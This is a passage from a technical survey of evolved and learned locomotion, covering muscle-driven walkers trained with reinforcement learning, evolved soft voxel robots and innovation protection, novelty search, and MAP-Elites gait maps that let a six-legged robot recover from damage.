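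Geijtenbeek and colleagues also delayed every feedback signal, as nerves do. Yin and colleagues had acknowledged that SIMBICON reacted without delay, so some of its motions might be stable in ways human motions are not. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, a body moving at 1.2 m/s travels 6 cm before its muscles can respond. Despite the delays, the muscle-driven creatures could cope with uneven ground and pushes and steer in a given direction. Different target speeds produced different gaits, although nobody specified a gait for each speed.

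Rewarding distance or speed was enough to make figures move, but to get natural-looking human gaits, these animation studies either added several penalties to the score or used realistic muscles and penalized the energy they used. Some gaits of Reil and Husbands' biped are a partial exception, though the springs in its joints may have helped.

### What deep reinforcement learning replaced and kept

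People still had to design the structure of all these controllers, choosing the poses, the balance rule or the reflexes before CMA-ES could tune them. The result usually suited only one character and one kind of movement. Deep reinforcement learning replaces much of that structure with a neural network.

Deep reinforcement learning kept some parts of the older controllers. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2016) compared networks that output torques, muscle activations, target angles or target speeds for the joints. It found that the choice could significantly affect how well a figure learned and moved, because a joint that works towards a target corrects small errors on its own. Some recent work also relies on recorded human movement for style. For example, *Reinforcement learning-based motion imitation for physiologically plausible musculoskeletal motor control*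 (2025) trains a body with 80 leg muscles to follow motion-capture recordings.

Geijtenbeek later returned to muscle-driven walking without recordings to imitate. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking by learning from biologically plausible objectives*, used the reward

$$r = r_{\text{vel}} - c_{\text{effort}} - c_{\text{pain}}$$

The first term rises to 1 as the body reaches its target speed of 1.2 m/s and stays there at higher speeds. The effort term penalizes muscle activity, abrupt changes in that activity and the number of muscles active at once. The network did not learn to walk if this penalty was strong from the start, so the program raised the weight on muscle activity only while the walker was doing well on speed.

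Even with realistic muscles and a penalty on effort, some walkers still overextended their knees and rested on the joint's mechanical limit, which kept the leg straight with little muscle activity. The "pain" term penalizes this and heavy loads on the feet. Schumacher and colleagues chose the terms' weights by comparing the resulting gaits with averaged human data, so the score contains some information about how people walk even though the network is never given a recording.

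They trained the same method on four bodies and compared it with an optimized reflex controller on the simplest body. The match in the table is the share of the gait cycle in which the average joint angles fell within one standard deviation of the human data.

| Controller | Body | Match with human gait | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | 2D, 18 muscles | 68% | 2.5 m |
| Neural network | 2D, 18 muscles | 67% | 10.4 m |
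| Neural network | 3D, 22 muscles | 73% | 5.6 m |
| Neural network | 3D, 90 muscles | 50% | 10.6 m |
| Neural network | 3D, 80 muscles | 43% | Not reported |

On the two-dimensional body, the network's main advantage over the reflex controller was robustness. It went about four times as far on slopes that were not in its training, although Schumacher and colleagues considered the reflex gait more natural. The difference in distance may be partly because the network had trained from varied starting positions, to which the reflex controllers were sensitive. The reflex controller did not produce stable gaits on the other three bodies. The human-likeness figures come from the most natural network across ten training runs, so a typical run may match people less well.

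Each body still needed its own training, which took up to a day, but all four used the same reward. The older approach is still in use. *A physiologically inspired hybrid CPG/Reflex controller for cycling simulations that generalizes to walking* (2025) combines a central pattern generator with reflexes and tunes them with CMA-ES for a body with nine muscles in each leg. The controller pedalled at 60, 75 and 85 revolutions per minute and could also walk, and its muscle activity in both tasks was consistent with measurements from people.

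## Soft creatures built from voxels

In 2013, Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots, whereas the animators' controllers had driven bodies that people designed. The robots had almost no controller, and no sensors or neurons. Each consisted of small cubes of material, called voxels, some of which swelled and shrank in a fixed rhythm. Evolution chose only which voxels to fill and with what material.

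### A body made of pulsing cubes

A robot grew inside a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 positions, so it could have up to 1,000 voxels. Four materials were available:

| Material | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| First muscle | Changes its volume by 20% in a steady rhythm |
| Second muscle | Does the same in the opposite phase |
| Soft support | Deforms only when its neighbours push or pull it |
| Hard support | Also passive, but resists deformation |

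The genotype was a CPPN, the function of position described earlier. It took each voxel's coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs. One output determined whether the voxel existed, and the highest of four others determined its material. If the voxels formed several separate pieces, the program kept only the most central one.

Simulators for such bodies usually reduce them to points with mass and elastic links between them. Lipson describes one that uses a network of beams and masses. In simplified form, a link of present length $\ell$ pulls its ends together with a force

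$$F = k\,[\,\ell - \ell_0(t)\,], \qquad \ell_0(t) = L\,[\,1 + a\sin(2\pi f t + \varphi)\,]$$

where $k$ is its stiffness and $\ell_0$ is its resting length. In a passive voxel $a$ is zero, so the resting length stays at $L$. In a muscle voxel it rises and falls $f$ times per second, and the two muscles have values of $\varphi$ half a cycle apart. A voxel that gains 20% in volume becomes about 6% longer on each side. If a link is 1 cm long with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a 6% increase in its resting length pushes the ends apart with 0.06 newtons until the surrounding material gives way.

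Fitness was the distance the centre of mass moved in ten pulse cycles. Each experimental condition had 35 runs, each with 30 robots and 1,000 generations.

### How a pulse becomes a step

One evolved gait resembles an inchworm's, and a simplified version shows how two opposed muscle regions can move a body. The simplified body is a flat back with a foot at each end. The upper half of the back is one muscle and the lower half is the other. When the upper half swells and the lower half shrinks, the back arches and draws the feet together. Half a cycle later, the back flattens and pushes them apart.

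This movement alone would leave the robot where it started, so it also needs a shape that shifts its weight between the feet. Suppose the robot weighs 10 newtons, the friction coefficient is 0.5, and the front foot carries 6 newtons while the back is arching. Friction can then hold the front foot with up to 3 newtons but the rear foot with only 2, so the rear foot slides forward. If the rear foot carries more of the weight while the back flattens, the rear foot stays in place and the front foot slides forward.

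| Time | Upper muscle | Lower muscle | Rear foot (cm) | Front foot (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Shrunken | Swollen | 0 | 10 |
| Half a cycle | Swollen | Shrunken | 2 | 10 |
| Full cycle | Shrunken | Swollen | 2 | 12 |

The robot gains 2 cm per cycle, or 20 cm in a trial. If the front foot always carried 6 newtons, the muscles would pulse in the same way, but the rear foot would slide forward 2 cm and then back, and the robot would get nowhere. The shape of the body therefore determines which foot holds and which one moves, a job that a walking controller normally does.

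### Encodings, materials and costs

Cheney and colleagues compared the CPPN with a direct encoding that stored five values for every voxel, 5,000 in all. The CPPN robots were much faster. They had large patches of a single material, so the voxels in a muscle patch pushed at the same time. In the directly encoded robots, materials looked randomly scattered, neighbouring voxels often worked against each other, and performance barely improved over 1,000 generations. Soft materials alone were not enough to produce good movement.

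The number of materials also mattered. Robots made of only one muscle material could only jump or bounce, and they stopped improving early. Adding a soft support material significantly increased the distance they travelled, and so did adding a second muscle material, which made most of the other gaits possible. The hard material made no significant difference on average, although a few robots used it like bone in long legs and galloped.

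To see how a cost would change the robots, Cheney and colleagues multiplied the distance by

$$1 - \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{maximum cost}}$$

If the penalty is based on the number of voxels, a robot that fills 400 of the 1,000 positions keeps 60% of its score, and one that fills the whole grid scores zero. Other runs penalized muscle voxels or the connections between voxels. Only the penalty on muscle reduced final performance significantly, but every penalty changed the bodies and gaits.

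Without a penalty in the score, evolution filled more of the grid and often produced "L-walkers", blocky robots that bend at a hinge. Three gaits appeared only with a penalty. "Jitters" bounced the back of a long body up and down, "jumpers" sprang along upright, and "wings" swept two arms down and out to the sides. Moving like an inchworm and pushing with a large hind leg were also common. Cheney and colleagues sorted the gaits by eye, using written definitions, and put all the robots online so that others could check. On this evidence, quite different gaits can cover about the same distance, and adding a small term to the score can affect which one evolves.

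They also asked several scientists to design fast robots by hand from the same materials. Nobody beat the evolved ones, though there were too few participants for a proper comparison.

### How a better body loses

In the 2013 robots, a voxel's material also set its timing, so the mismatch described earlier between new bodies and old controllers could hardly occur. When the body and controller can change separately, selection can reject a better body because of this mismatch.

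Suppose a robot swings each leg from rest with a constant torque at the hip for a fixed time. A mutation makes the legs 30% longer but no thicker. A uniform leg's resistance to being swung grows with the cube of its length, so it rises by a factor of $1.3^3 \approx 2.2$. Ignoring gravity, the same torque swings the longer leg through only 46% of the original angle. The step is the angle times the leg's length, so it shrinks to 59% of its original length.

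| Legs | Hip torque | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Tuned to the short legs | 20 |
| Long | Tuned to the short legs | 11.8 |
| Long | 2.2 times as strong | 26 |

With a stronger torque, the long-legged body is better by 6 cm, but without it that body scores 11.8 against 20, so selection discards it. The stronger torque can't easily evolve first either, because it would swing the short legs more than twice as far as they should go and might topple the robot. The two changes have to happen together, but in many of these systems each mutation changes only the body or only the controller.

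Cheney, Bongard and colleagues found in 2016 that evolution had more trouble improving bodies than controllers, and that bodies stopped changing early in a run. *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, which they published in 2017, uses a similar thought experiment to explain the problem. Their explanation was that the body translates the controller's commands into effects on the world, so a change to the body can alter what every command does, while a change to the controller alters some commands.

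This may be another reason evolved bodies have not become much more complex since Sims's creatures, which average about six parts in his figures.

### Protection for new bodies

In the 2017 paper, published in a journal in 2018, Cheney and colleagues tested a remedy that gives a new body time to acquire a suitable controller. The program records each robot's "morphological age", the number of generations since its body last changed. A robot can eliminate another only if it performs better and its body is no older.

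In the example, the short-legged robot might have had the same body for 200 generations. It cannot eliminate the long-legged newcomer, because the newcomer's age is zero. Another robot with a new body can eliminate the newcomer if it covers 14 cm, so the program does not spend much time on bad designs. If the newcomer's descendants cover 26 cm after 40 generations of changes to the controller alone, they are younger than the short-legged robot and travel farther, so they eliminate it.

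The robots had up to 125 voxels, and a second CPPN set the timing of each muscle voxel. There were 30 runs of 5,000 generations for each method:

| Method | Mean distance (voxel lengths) | Times per run a new body started worse than its parent and later overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| Protection after a change of controller | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Protection after a change of body | 32.0 | 76.7 |

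The second row controls for the variety that any kind of protection maintains in a population. Protecting new controllers made no significant difference, which supports the view that bodies are harder to change than controllers. Without protection, major changes to the body had usually stopped by generation 50, and many of the best robots were cubes without limbs. Making body mutations more or less frequent had not solved this problem in preliminary tests. When new bodies were protected, several runs that started from different shapes reached the same body, with one leg at the front and one at the back.

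In bodies with up to 1,000 voxels, changing a few voxels hardly affects how the body works, so Cheney and colleagues reset the age only when more than 20% of the voxels changed. In trials with neural-network controllers that responded to feedback, robots with this threshold travelled 31.3 voxel lengths. Robots with protection but no threshold travelled 17.2, and robots without protection travelled 13.9.

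All of these robots were soft, and their control was spread through the body. In a rigid robot, a mutation can add a limb that the existing controller has no output for. New bodies might therefore need protection even more in rigid robots, but the paper did not test this.

### Evolution Gym and a map of every small body

For years, researchers tested such methods on their own simulators and tasks, which made the results hard to compare. In 2021, Jagdeep Bhatia and colleagues released Evolution Gym, a two-dimensional simulator with a shared set of tasks, including crossing difficult ground and pushing, carrying, throwing or catching a box. According to Wang and colleagues, who used it for their graph-network controllers, work before Evolution Gym had relied mostly on simple repetitive control and basic locomotion.

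A robot in Evolution Gym is a grid of squares. Each square is empty, rigid, soft, or a muscle that stretches horizontally or vertically. The simulator models a square as four point masses joined by six springs, one along each side and one along each diagonal. If it had no diagonal springs, a square could collapse into a flat diamond without stretching any of the others. A controller, often a neural network, sets how far each muscle should stretch or shrink. A 5 × 5 grid allows about $3 \times 10^{17}$ arrangements.

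Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, chose a 3 × 3 grid so that they could test every body. They required at least three muscles, which left 1,305,840 bodies. For each body, they evolved a neural network controller with 1,417 parameters over 300 generations, scoring it on progress across flat ground. They used the best score each body reached to estimate its potential, meaning how well it can perform with a suitable controller.

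They then evolved bodies and controllers together with three methods, in 100 runs of 10,000 generations each. Because they already had an estimate for every body, they could check whether each run had ended on a good one. They called a body near-optimal if its potential lay in the top 30% of the range of scores, and only 308 bodies met that threshold.

| Method | What it shelters from competition | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended one voxel away from a better body |
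|---|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness optimization | Families that started recently | 17 | 78 |
| MAP-Elites | The best robot for each number of muscle and passive voxels | 22 | 38 |
| Innovation protection | Recently changed bodies | 13 | 57 |

When Mertan and Cheney evolved bodies alone and scored each by its estimated potential, the search consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations. Good bodies were not hard to reach, so the joint search over bodies and controllers had failed for another reason. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (Mertan and Cheney, 2024) had reported the same contrast in two other sets of bodies and two environments.

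In the recorded runs, when a child's body differed from its parent's, its score dropped by more than the difference in potential between the two bodies. As a result, all three methods regularly eliminated children with more potential than the robots they kept. Early choices made this worse because, among the best 1% of bodies, scores in the first generations of training had no correlation with the final ranking. A body could get ahead by luck, gain a well-tuned controller, and then beat better bodies that arrived later.

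Innovation protection did worst here, but its success in 2017 was against ordinary selection, whereas the other two methods in the 2025 study protect weak newcomers too. Mertan and Cheney also protected every change of a single square, without a threshold. Innovation protection still found the best single robot of all 300 runs. The results show that protection is not a complete solution, at least for these small bodies, but they don't overturn the finding that it is better than no protection.

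The map does not rank the best bodies reliably because three hundred generations were too few. The later runs found better controllers for 94,201 of the 1,305,840 bodies. Mertan and Cheney updated the map accordingly and treat all its estimates as lower limits.

Mertan and Cheney also found a possible benefit of evolving the body and controller together. They took the five best bodies, kept each one fixed, and evolved a new controller for it ten times. For two of the five, a new controller was very unlikely to match the one that had evolved while the body was changing. A controller that has to work in a series of different bodies may avoid dead ends that trap one trained for the final body alone. But it took 300 larger runs to find these examples, so they present this only as a hypothesis.

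### How long to train each body

An obvious answer to unfair tests is to train a new controller for every body before comparing scores. This takes a lot of computation, and training that stops too soon brings the problem back in another form. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, describe a body's score after $C$ rounds of training as

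$$f = A\,\tanh\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{C}{C^*}\right)$$

where $A$ is the highest score the body can reach, $\alpha$ is how quickly it learns, and $C^*$ is enough training for nearly any body, 3,000 rounds in their experiments.

A fast learner with $A = 6$ and $\alpha = 4$ would lead a slow one with $A = 10$ and $\alpha = 1.5$ by 5.2 to 4.6 after 1,000 rounds, a common setting in earlier work. After 3,000 rounds, it would trail by 6.0 to 9.1. Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between $A$ and $\alpha$ among 250 high-performing bodies on a carrying task, so learning speed was a poor predictor of how good a body could become.

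Their method, AdaControl, looks for this bias during evolution. In each generation it does the following:

1. It trains every robot for 500 rounds and provisionally picks the survivors.
2. It estimates $\alpha$ for each robot from the learning curve so far.
3. If the survivors learn more than 10% faster on average than the population as a whole, it trains every robot for another 100 rounds and picks again.
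4. It stops when the difference is small enough or training reaches 2,000 rounds.

On three Evolution Gym tasks, AdaControl trained each robot for an average of 584 to 1,064 rounds, 65 to 81% fewer than full training, and found bodies of comparable quality. The good bodies it found were more varied than those from two methods that generate designs with large neural networks. Each result comes from five runs, and only one of the tasks, crossing a soft bridge, was locomotion. Song and colleagues chose the 10% threshold by trying several values on the same three tasks, so it may need adjusting for other tasks.

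Results from Song and colleagues cast doubt on a 2021 finding by Agrim Gupta and colleagues that evolved bodies learn faster from one generation to the next. Song's team saw a clear rise in learning speed when training was short and almost none when it was long. They conclude that the rise came from cutting training off early, not from a general tendency of evolution.

Robots can also save training time by reusing one another's controllers. In experiments by de Bruin and colleagues, each new robot tried 50 controllers, the first eight of which came from robots in the previous generation. These robots outperformed those that learned alone. De Bruin and colleagues then retrained the best bodies from each method from scratch, with 500 trials instead of 50, and the differences disappeared on all three tasks. Sharing had produced better controllers within 50 trials, but the bodies it selected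 had no more potential than the others.

Song and colleagues did not let bodies inherit controllers because earlier studies had found that inherited controllers favour bodies with a head start. De Bruin and colleagues saw no sign of this in the variety of evolved bodies, which declined equally with and without shared controllers. AdaControl trains a controller from scratch for every body, so it could miss controllers like the two that Mertan and Cheney could reach only through a series of changing bodies. Nobody has yet compared these remedies on the complete map of small bodies, where the best answers are roughly known.

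### From simulated voxels to physical bodies

Most voxel robots exist only in simulation. Lipson points out that even a correct simulation of a soft body is hard to match to reality, because experimenters must measure how each material stretches and loses energy, how different materials join, and how much they grip the floor. Jonathan Hiller and Lipson built one evolved design and placed it in a pressure chamber, where its active material could swell and shrink by 20%, as in the simulator.

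Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, built evolved designs out of living cells instead. *Living robots* (2020), a commentary on the work, describes bodies about a millimetre across, built from embryonic stem cells of the African clawed frog. A computer designed their shapes for particular functions, such as locomotion. Skin cells were the passive voxels and heart muscle cells were the active ones. The researchers shaped the tissue to follow a simulated design, and the resulting bodies could move themselves along the bottom of a dish. The design consisted of a shape and an arrangement of the two tissues, and it needed no separate controller because heart muscle cells contract on their own.

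## A six-legged robot that recovers from damage

Protecting new bodies helped the voxel robots because a design that scores badly at first can lead to a better one. Novelty search goes further by ignoring the score and selecting creatures that behave differently from earlier ones. MAP-Elites, a later method, uses the score again, but only to compare creatures that behave alike. It produced about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot, which could usually use them to find a new way to walk about a minute after losing a leg.

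### Selecting for difference

Lehman and colleagues trace novelty search to a website for evolving pictures. Kenneth Stanley, one of its developers, was breeding variants of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not been trying to make. Stanley and Joel Lehman then developed novelty search, which has no target.

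The experimenter chooses how to describe a creature's behaviour in numbers, and the program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the behaviour is where a two-legged walker falls. Earlier walkers lunged forward and fell at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 m. Another lunge to 1.5 m has a novelty of only 0.07. A walker that takes two unsteady steps and falls at 0.6 m has a novelty of 0.9, so novelty search ranks it above the lunge, even though a distance score would rank it lower.

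In 2011, Lehman and Stanley compared the two kinds of selection on a simulated biped much like Reil and Husbands'. Its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. A trial lasted up to 15 seconds and ended if the biped fell. Both versions used NEAT with the same settings. One rewarded the square of the distance from the start, and the other rewarded novelty, measured from the body's position at each second of the trial. They ran each version 50 times.

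| Result | Novelty | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the best walkers (m) | 4.04 | 2.88 |
| Longest distance in any run (m) | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| Type of gait | Repeated steps in 80% of runs | Fewer than four steps in over 40% of runs |
| Average connections in the best networks | 88 | 273 |

Most random controllers for this body fall almost immediately, and so do their mutants. When controllers are scored by distance, those that lunge far before falling can therefore take over the population. A controller that has started to alternate its legs but falls sooner scores lower and disappears, even though a few more mutations might have made it walk.

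Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by position, so a biped could stand out from many earlier falls by travelling farther. This partly rewarded distance, so the experiment does not show that evolution needs no guidance. In another test, novelty search solved a difficult closed maze in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness to the exit solved it in three. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs, because a robot could keep reaching new places outside the maze without learning to get through it.

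A student paper, *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, reports that distance fitness beat novelty search by a substantial margin in every experiment. This is weaker evidence than Lehman and Stanley's 100 runs, but it suggests that which method does better depends on the details of the task.

### The best of each kind

Novelty search has little reason to refine a gait once it has found it. MAP-Elites keeps the variety but also looks for the best solution of each kind, which makes it a quality-diversity method. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, introduced it for their six-legged robot. The experimenter chooses a few measures of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. After storing some random solutions, the program repeats four steps:

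1. It picks a stored solution at random, with an equal chance for each.
2. It makes a copy and mutates it.
3. It simulates the copy and records its behaviour and its performance.
4. It stores the copy if its cell is empty or holds a worse solution, and otherwise discards it.

In an invented example, one measure is the average share of time that a robot's left feet touch the ground, and the other is the same average for its right feet. Each measure has three levels, divided at 33% and 67%, so the map has nine cells.

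| Gait | Parent | Left feet on the ground | Right feet on the ground | Speed (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (random) | 50% | 50% | 0.20 | Fills an empty cell |
| B | A | 50% | 20% | 0.06 | Fills another empty cell |
| C | A | 55% | 45% | 0.17 | Loses to A in the same cell |
| D | B | 45% | 60% | 0.26 | Replaces A |

Selection by speed alone would probably have removed B. MAP-Elites keeps it because no other gait in the map uses the feet that way, and B then produces a child that beats A.

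Mouret and Clune (2015) describe the method in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* as simpler than earlier ones that combined novelty with competition between similar creatures. They call their experimental data preliminary and ask readers not to draw firm conclusions about the method's performance yet.

### A map of 13,000 gaits

The robot had 18 motors, three in each leg, and a depth camera that it used to estimate its speed. Each joint followed a periodic signal, so the search did not have to find a rhythm. Six numbers per leg, 36 in all, set the size, timing and shape of the movements. Each number had 21 possible values, which allows about $4 \times 10^{47}$ controllers.

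Cully and colleagues described each gait by six numbers, the share of time each foot touched the ground. Each share had five possible levels, from 0 to 100%, so the map had $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. They measured performance as the distance the robot moved forward in five seconds.

They ran MAP-Elites on a simulation of the undamaged robot for 40 million trials, equivalent to more than six years of walking, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer. Each resulting map held about 13,000 gaits. In a comparison with 20 million trials, MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 m/s, while random sampling filled about 8,600 with gaits that averaged 0.06 m/s.

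None of these simulations included damage, but the map could still help an injured robot because it contained fast gaits that hardly used a particular leg. When the robot lost its middle left leg, for example, many of the gaits that still worked had relied little on that leg.

### Choosing the next trial

After an injury, most of the speeds in the map are wrong, and testing 13,000 gaits would take more than a day. The robot therefore uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty. The predictions start at the simulated speeds. After one trial, ignoring a small allowance for measurement noise, the new prediction for gait $x$ is

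$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x, \chi)\,[\,m - P(\chi)\,]$$

where $P$ is the speed in the map, $\chi$ is the gait that the robot tested and $m$ is its measured speed. The similarity $k$ is 1 for the tested gait itself and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the feet differently. With the settings Cully and colleagues chose, it is 0.75 for two gaits that differ by 25 percentage points in the use of one foot, and 0.06 if they differ by 100 points. One disappointing trial therefore lowers the predictions for a whole family of gaits.

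The program next tests the gait with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the program favours unfamiliar gaits. Cully and colleagues set $\kappa$ to only 0.05 because the simulations had already done most of the exploring.

Suppose a map contains three gaits, and the damaged robot first tests A, the fastest in simulation. It measures 0.12 m/s instead of 0.40.

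| Gait | Similarity to A | Prediction before the trial (m/s) | Prediction after the trial (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The robot now skips B and tests C, which reaches 0.28 m/s. The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest predicted speed left in the map, so it stops here. If a fourth gait still had a predicted speed of 0.35 m/s, the threshold would be 0.315 m/s and the robot would continue.

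One setting controls how far the result of a trial spreads through the map. If it spreads too little, the robot has to test many near-copies of a failed gait, and if it spreads too far, a single bad trial can rule out good gaits. Cully and colleagues compared a range of values in simulation and chose one at which a trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10% of the map.

### Results on the physical robot

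Cully and colleagues made eight maps and used each one five times in each of six conditions, for 240 runs on the physical robot. They compared the resulting gaits with a hand-designed tripod gait.

| Condition | Median speed after adaptation (m/s) | Tripod gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
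| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically found a new gait in eight trials and 66 seconds. The undamaged robot needed three trials and 24 seconds, and the repaired one needed 3.5 trials and 29 seconds. The paper's claim of recovery in under two minutes holds for a typical run, but the slowest 5% of the damaged runs took more than 134 seconds. Two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule, and the robot then used the best gait it had tested.

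The robot also recovered only partially, reaching between 53 and 75% of its undamaged speed with one or two legs damaged. The tripod gait is an easy baseline to beat because it relies on all six legs and cannot change.

A comparison with other search methods is more informative. Cully and colleagues ran it in simulation, removing each leg in turn and allowing 17 trials:

| Where the robot searches | How it chooses trials | Median best speed (m/s) |
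|---|---|---|
| Map | Gaussian process, starting from simulated speeds | 0.26 |
| Map | At random | 0.21 |
| Map | Gaussian process, without simulated speeds | 0.20 |
| Map | Policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method | 0.13 |
| All 36 parameters | Gaussian process | 0.04 |
| All 36 parameters | Policy gradient | 0.02 |

Most of the advantage comes from the map. Picking stored gaits at random works fairly well because the map contains many kinds of fast gaits. The Gaussian process improves on random picking only if it starts from the simulated speeds. Even with 150 trials, the searches through all 36 parameters reached no more than 0.08 m/s.

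### Walking without feet

One cell of the map was for gaits in which no foot touches the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought this cell would be impossible to fill, but MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. This counted as no foot contact because the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had turned over.

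Lehman and colleagues count elbow-walking as a valid solution because it does not rely on a simulator fault or defeat the purpose of the score. The team wanted the fastest gait for every pattern of foot contact, and elbow-walking was a gait for one of those patterns. In a search for speed alone, it would have had to compete with every other gait.

MAP-Elites produced a similar surprise with a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places as possible. When the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, they expected the arm only to push the box around. Instead, the search found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the fingers apart and stuck between them, which let the arm carry it.

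### A robot that infers its own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a different kind of recovery with a four-legged robot. It had eight motorized joints but no built-in description of how its parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then searched for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way.

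The program next chose the movement for which the candidate bodies' predictions differed most. If one candidate predicts a tilt of 20 degrees to the left and another predicts 5 degrees to the right, trying the movement can rule out at least one of them. After 16 movements, the program used the most accurate candidate to evolve a gait in simulation, and the robot carried it out. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process, inferred that the leg was shorter and produced a new gait.

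In 30 experiments with each method, choosing movements by disagreement identified the body correctly more often than choosing them at random. The gaits moved the physical robot forward, though the distances differed from those in simulation.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's robot corrects its model of its body and then needs that model to be accurate enough to design a gait. Cully and colleagues' robot measures how fast each gait it tries moves the damaged body, so it can correct for both the damage and errors in the simulator without working out which leg is broken. However, it can choose only among gaits already in its map, while the earlier robot can evolve new ones for the changed body.

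### The choice of measures

The six measures of foot contact may build in knowledge of which differences matter after a leg injury, so Cully and colleagues also tested ten other sets of measures, including the tilt of the body, the energy used by each leg and the force under each foot. In simulation, the median speeds after 17 trials were all within 17% of the speed with foot contact. On the physical robot, they tested maps based on body tilt in two conditions, and the results were qualitatively similar.

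They also drew six measures at random from a pool of 63. These maps gave a median speed of 0.232 m/s, compared with 0.241 for foot contact, but their slowest runs were worse, with a 5th percentile of 0.14 m/s compared with 0.19 for foot contact. All 63 measures described something relevant to walking, so the random draw did not fully remove the designer's influence. The result shows that the choice among reasonable measures is not critical for this robot, but it does not show that any measure would work.

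Cully and colleagues also built maps for a second robot, an eight-joint arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They described each posture only by the position of the gripper. With 12 of 14 kinds of damage, the arm always got within 5 cm of the centre of the bin. With the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs. The maps lacked the postures that would have worked after this damage, which they attribute mainly to their simple description of behaviour.

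### The cost of the map and the simulator

Cully and colleagues accept that making the map takes a lot of computation, but point out that each robot design needs only one map, made before the robot is deployed. Maps made with fewer trials may be nearly as useful. In the comparison of measures, which used only 3 million trials per map, the damaged robot reached 0.241 m/s with the foot-contact measure. In a similar test with the full 40 million trials, it reached 0.26 m/s.

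Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of trials. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, assume that the genotypes of the best solutions should often lie close together, even when their behaviours differ. Searching mainly in that region could fill the map with fewer trials. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) combines MAP-Elites with a statistical model of performance. The fixed grid makes it easier to choose which solutions to test and add to that model.

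The need for a simulator is harder to avoid. The best gaits in the simulated maps reached about 0.40 m/s, but the undamaged physical robot typically settled on one that reached 0.32 m/s. Some of this difference may come from the stopping rule, which accepts a gait before the robot has tested every promising one. Physical trials can correct for moderate simulator errors, but not if every gait in the map fails on the real robot.

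Maps made on flat ground can also work on gentle slopes. In simulations with one leg missing, the robot found gaits faster than 0.2 m/s within 15 trials on slopes of up to 10 degrees. On steeper slopes, it was slower and needed more trials. Cully and colleagues attribute this to the simple controller, which could not keep the legs vertical on a slope.

### Recovery without a map in 2025

Researchers still use quality-diversity methods to explore bodies and gaits, as in the 2025 tests on small voxel robots and the 2026 search for swimming filaments.

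In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, Farghdani and Chhabra (2025) present a way to recover from damage without the map or physical trials. They consider trial and error risky because a bad gait could damage the robot further. Their program receives a list of the legs that still work and first chooses a safe order for lifting them. With five working legs, the robot lifts two, then two, then one. With four, it lifts one at a time, so three feet always support it. The method needs at least two working legs on each side.

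The program then runs an evolutionary search on a simulation of the damaged robot. It adjusts 14 numbers, which set the position of each foot's path and the length and height of the steps. The fitness function is

$$F = \frac{w_1\,y^2}{1 + w_2\,x^2 + w_3\,\psi^2 + w_4\,\Delta\phi^2 + w_5\,\Delta\theta^2}$$

where $y$ is the distance forward, $x$ is the sideways drift, $\psi$ is the change in heading, and $\Delta\phi$ and $\Delta\theta$ are the largest roll and pitch of the body. The weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ set the importance of each term. A robot that lurches or turns can therefore lose to a slower one that walks straight. The method restored walking in a physical six-legged robot in under an hour.

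| Robot | What it knows about the damage | Work after the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Bongard, Zykov and Lipson | Infers the new body from its movements | 16 test movements, then a search for a gait in simulation |
| Cully and colleagues | Only that its performance has dropped | Typically eight walking trials, in about a minute |
| Farghdani and Chhabra | Receives a list of the working legs | A search in simulation, in under an hour |

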